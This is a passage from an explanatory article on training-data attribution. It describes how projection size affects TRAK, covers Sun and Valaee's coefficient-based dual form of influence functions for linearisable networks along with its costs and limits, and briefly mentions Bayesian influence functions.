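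A larger projection doesn't always improve predictions of retraining either. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues found that TRAK's score fell once k passed a certain size. They suggest that a small projection regularises, which would matter more for TRAK because it uses no damping.

### Coefficients on training examples

Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, avoid approximating the Hessian by changing what they solve for. They consider a network that behaves as if it were linear in its parameters, trained with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Training moves such a network only along directions that appear in the training examples' gradients. Any change caused by removing data therefore has the form

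change in parameters = Σ αⱼ gⱼ

where gⱼ is the gradient of one output on one training example. Instead of finding a change for every parameter, Sun and Valaee find the coefficients α, of which there are as many as training examples times outputs. One of their networks had about 2.9 million parameters but only 2,000 training images in ten classes, so it needed 20,000 coefficients. The coefficients of the removed examples are known in advance, because they must cancel what those examples originally contributed. Removing more data therefore leaves fewer coefficients to find.

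Sun and Valaee tested their method on two linearised networks, removing between 10% and 90% of the data, either from all classes or from a single class. It was generally faster than ordinary influence functions and approximated the retrained parameters about as well. The method uses every parameter and every training example, so it doesn't require choosing layers or a candidate pool.

But the method does need the dot product between every pair of training gradients, which means 400 million numbers for the small MNIST example and about 10¹⁸ for ImageNet, with its 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes. Another limitation is that ordinary networks behave almost linearly only if the penalty is strong, and a strong penalty lowered test accuracy in the experiments. With a weaker penalty, both the new method and ordinary influence functions became unreliable. Sun and Valaee suggest that the method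 may suit fine-tuning, where parameters often stay close to their starting values.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inverse Hessian with averages over a probability distribution of parameter values. This avoids the problem that a neural network's Hessian often has no inverse, but the paper lists models of about 3 billion parameters and datasets of 50 million tokens as the method's current limits.
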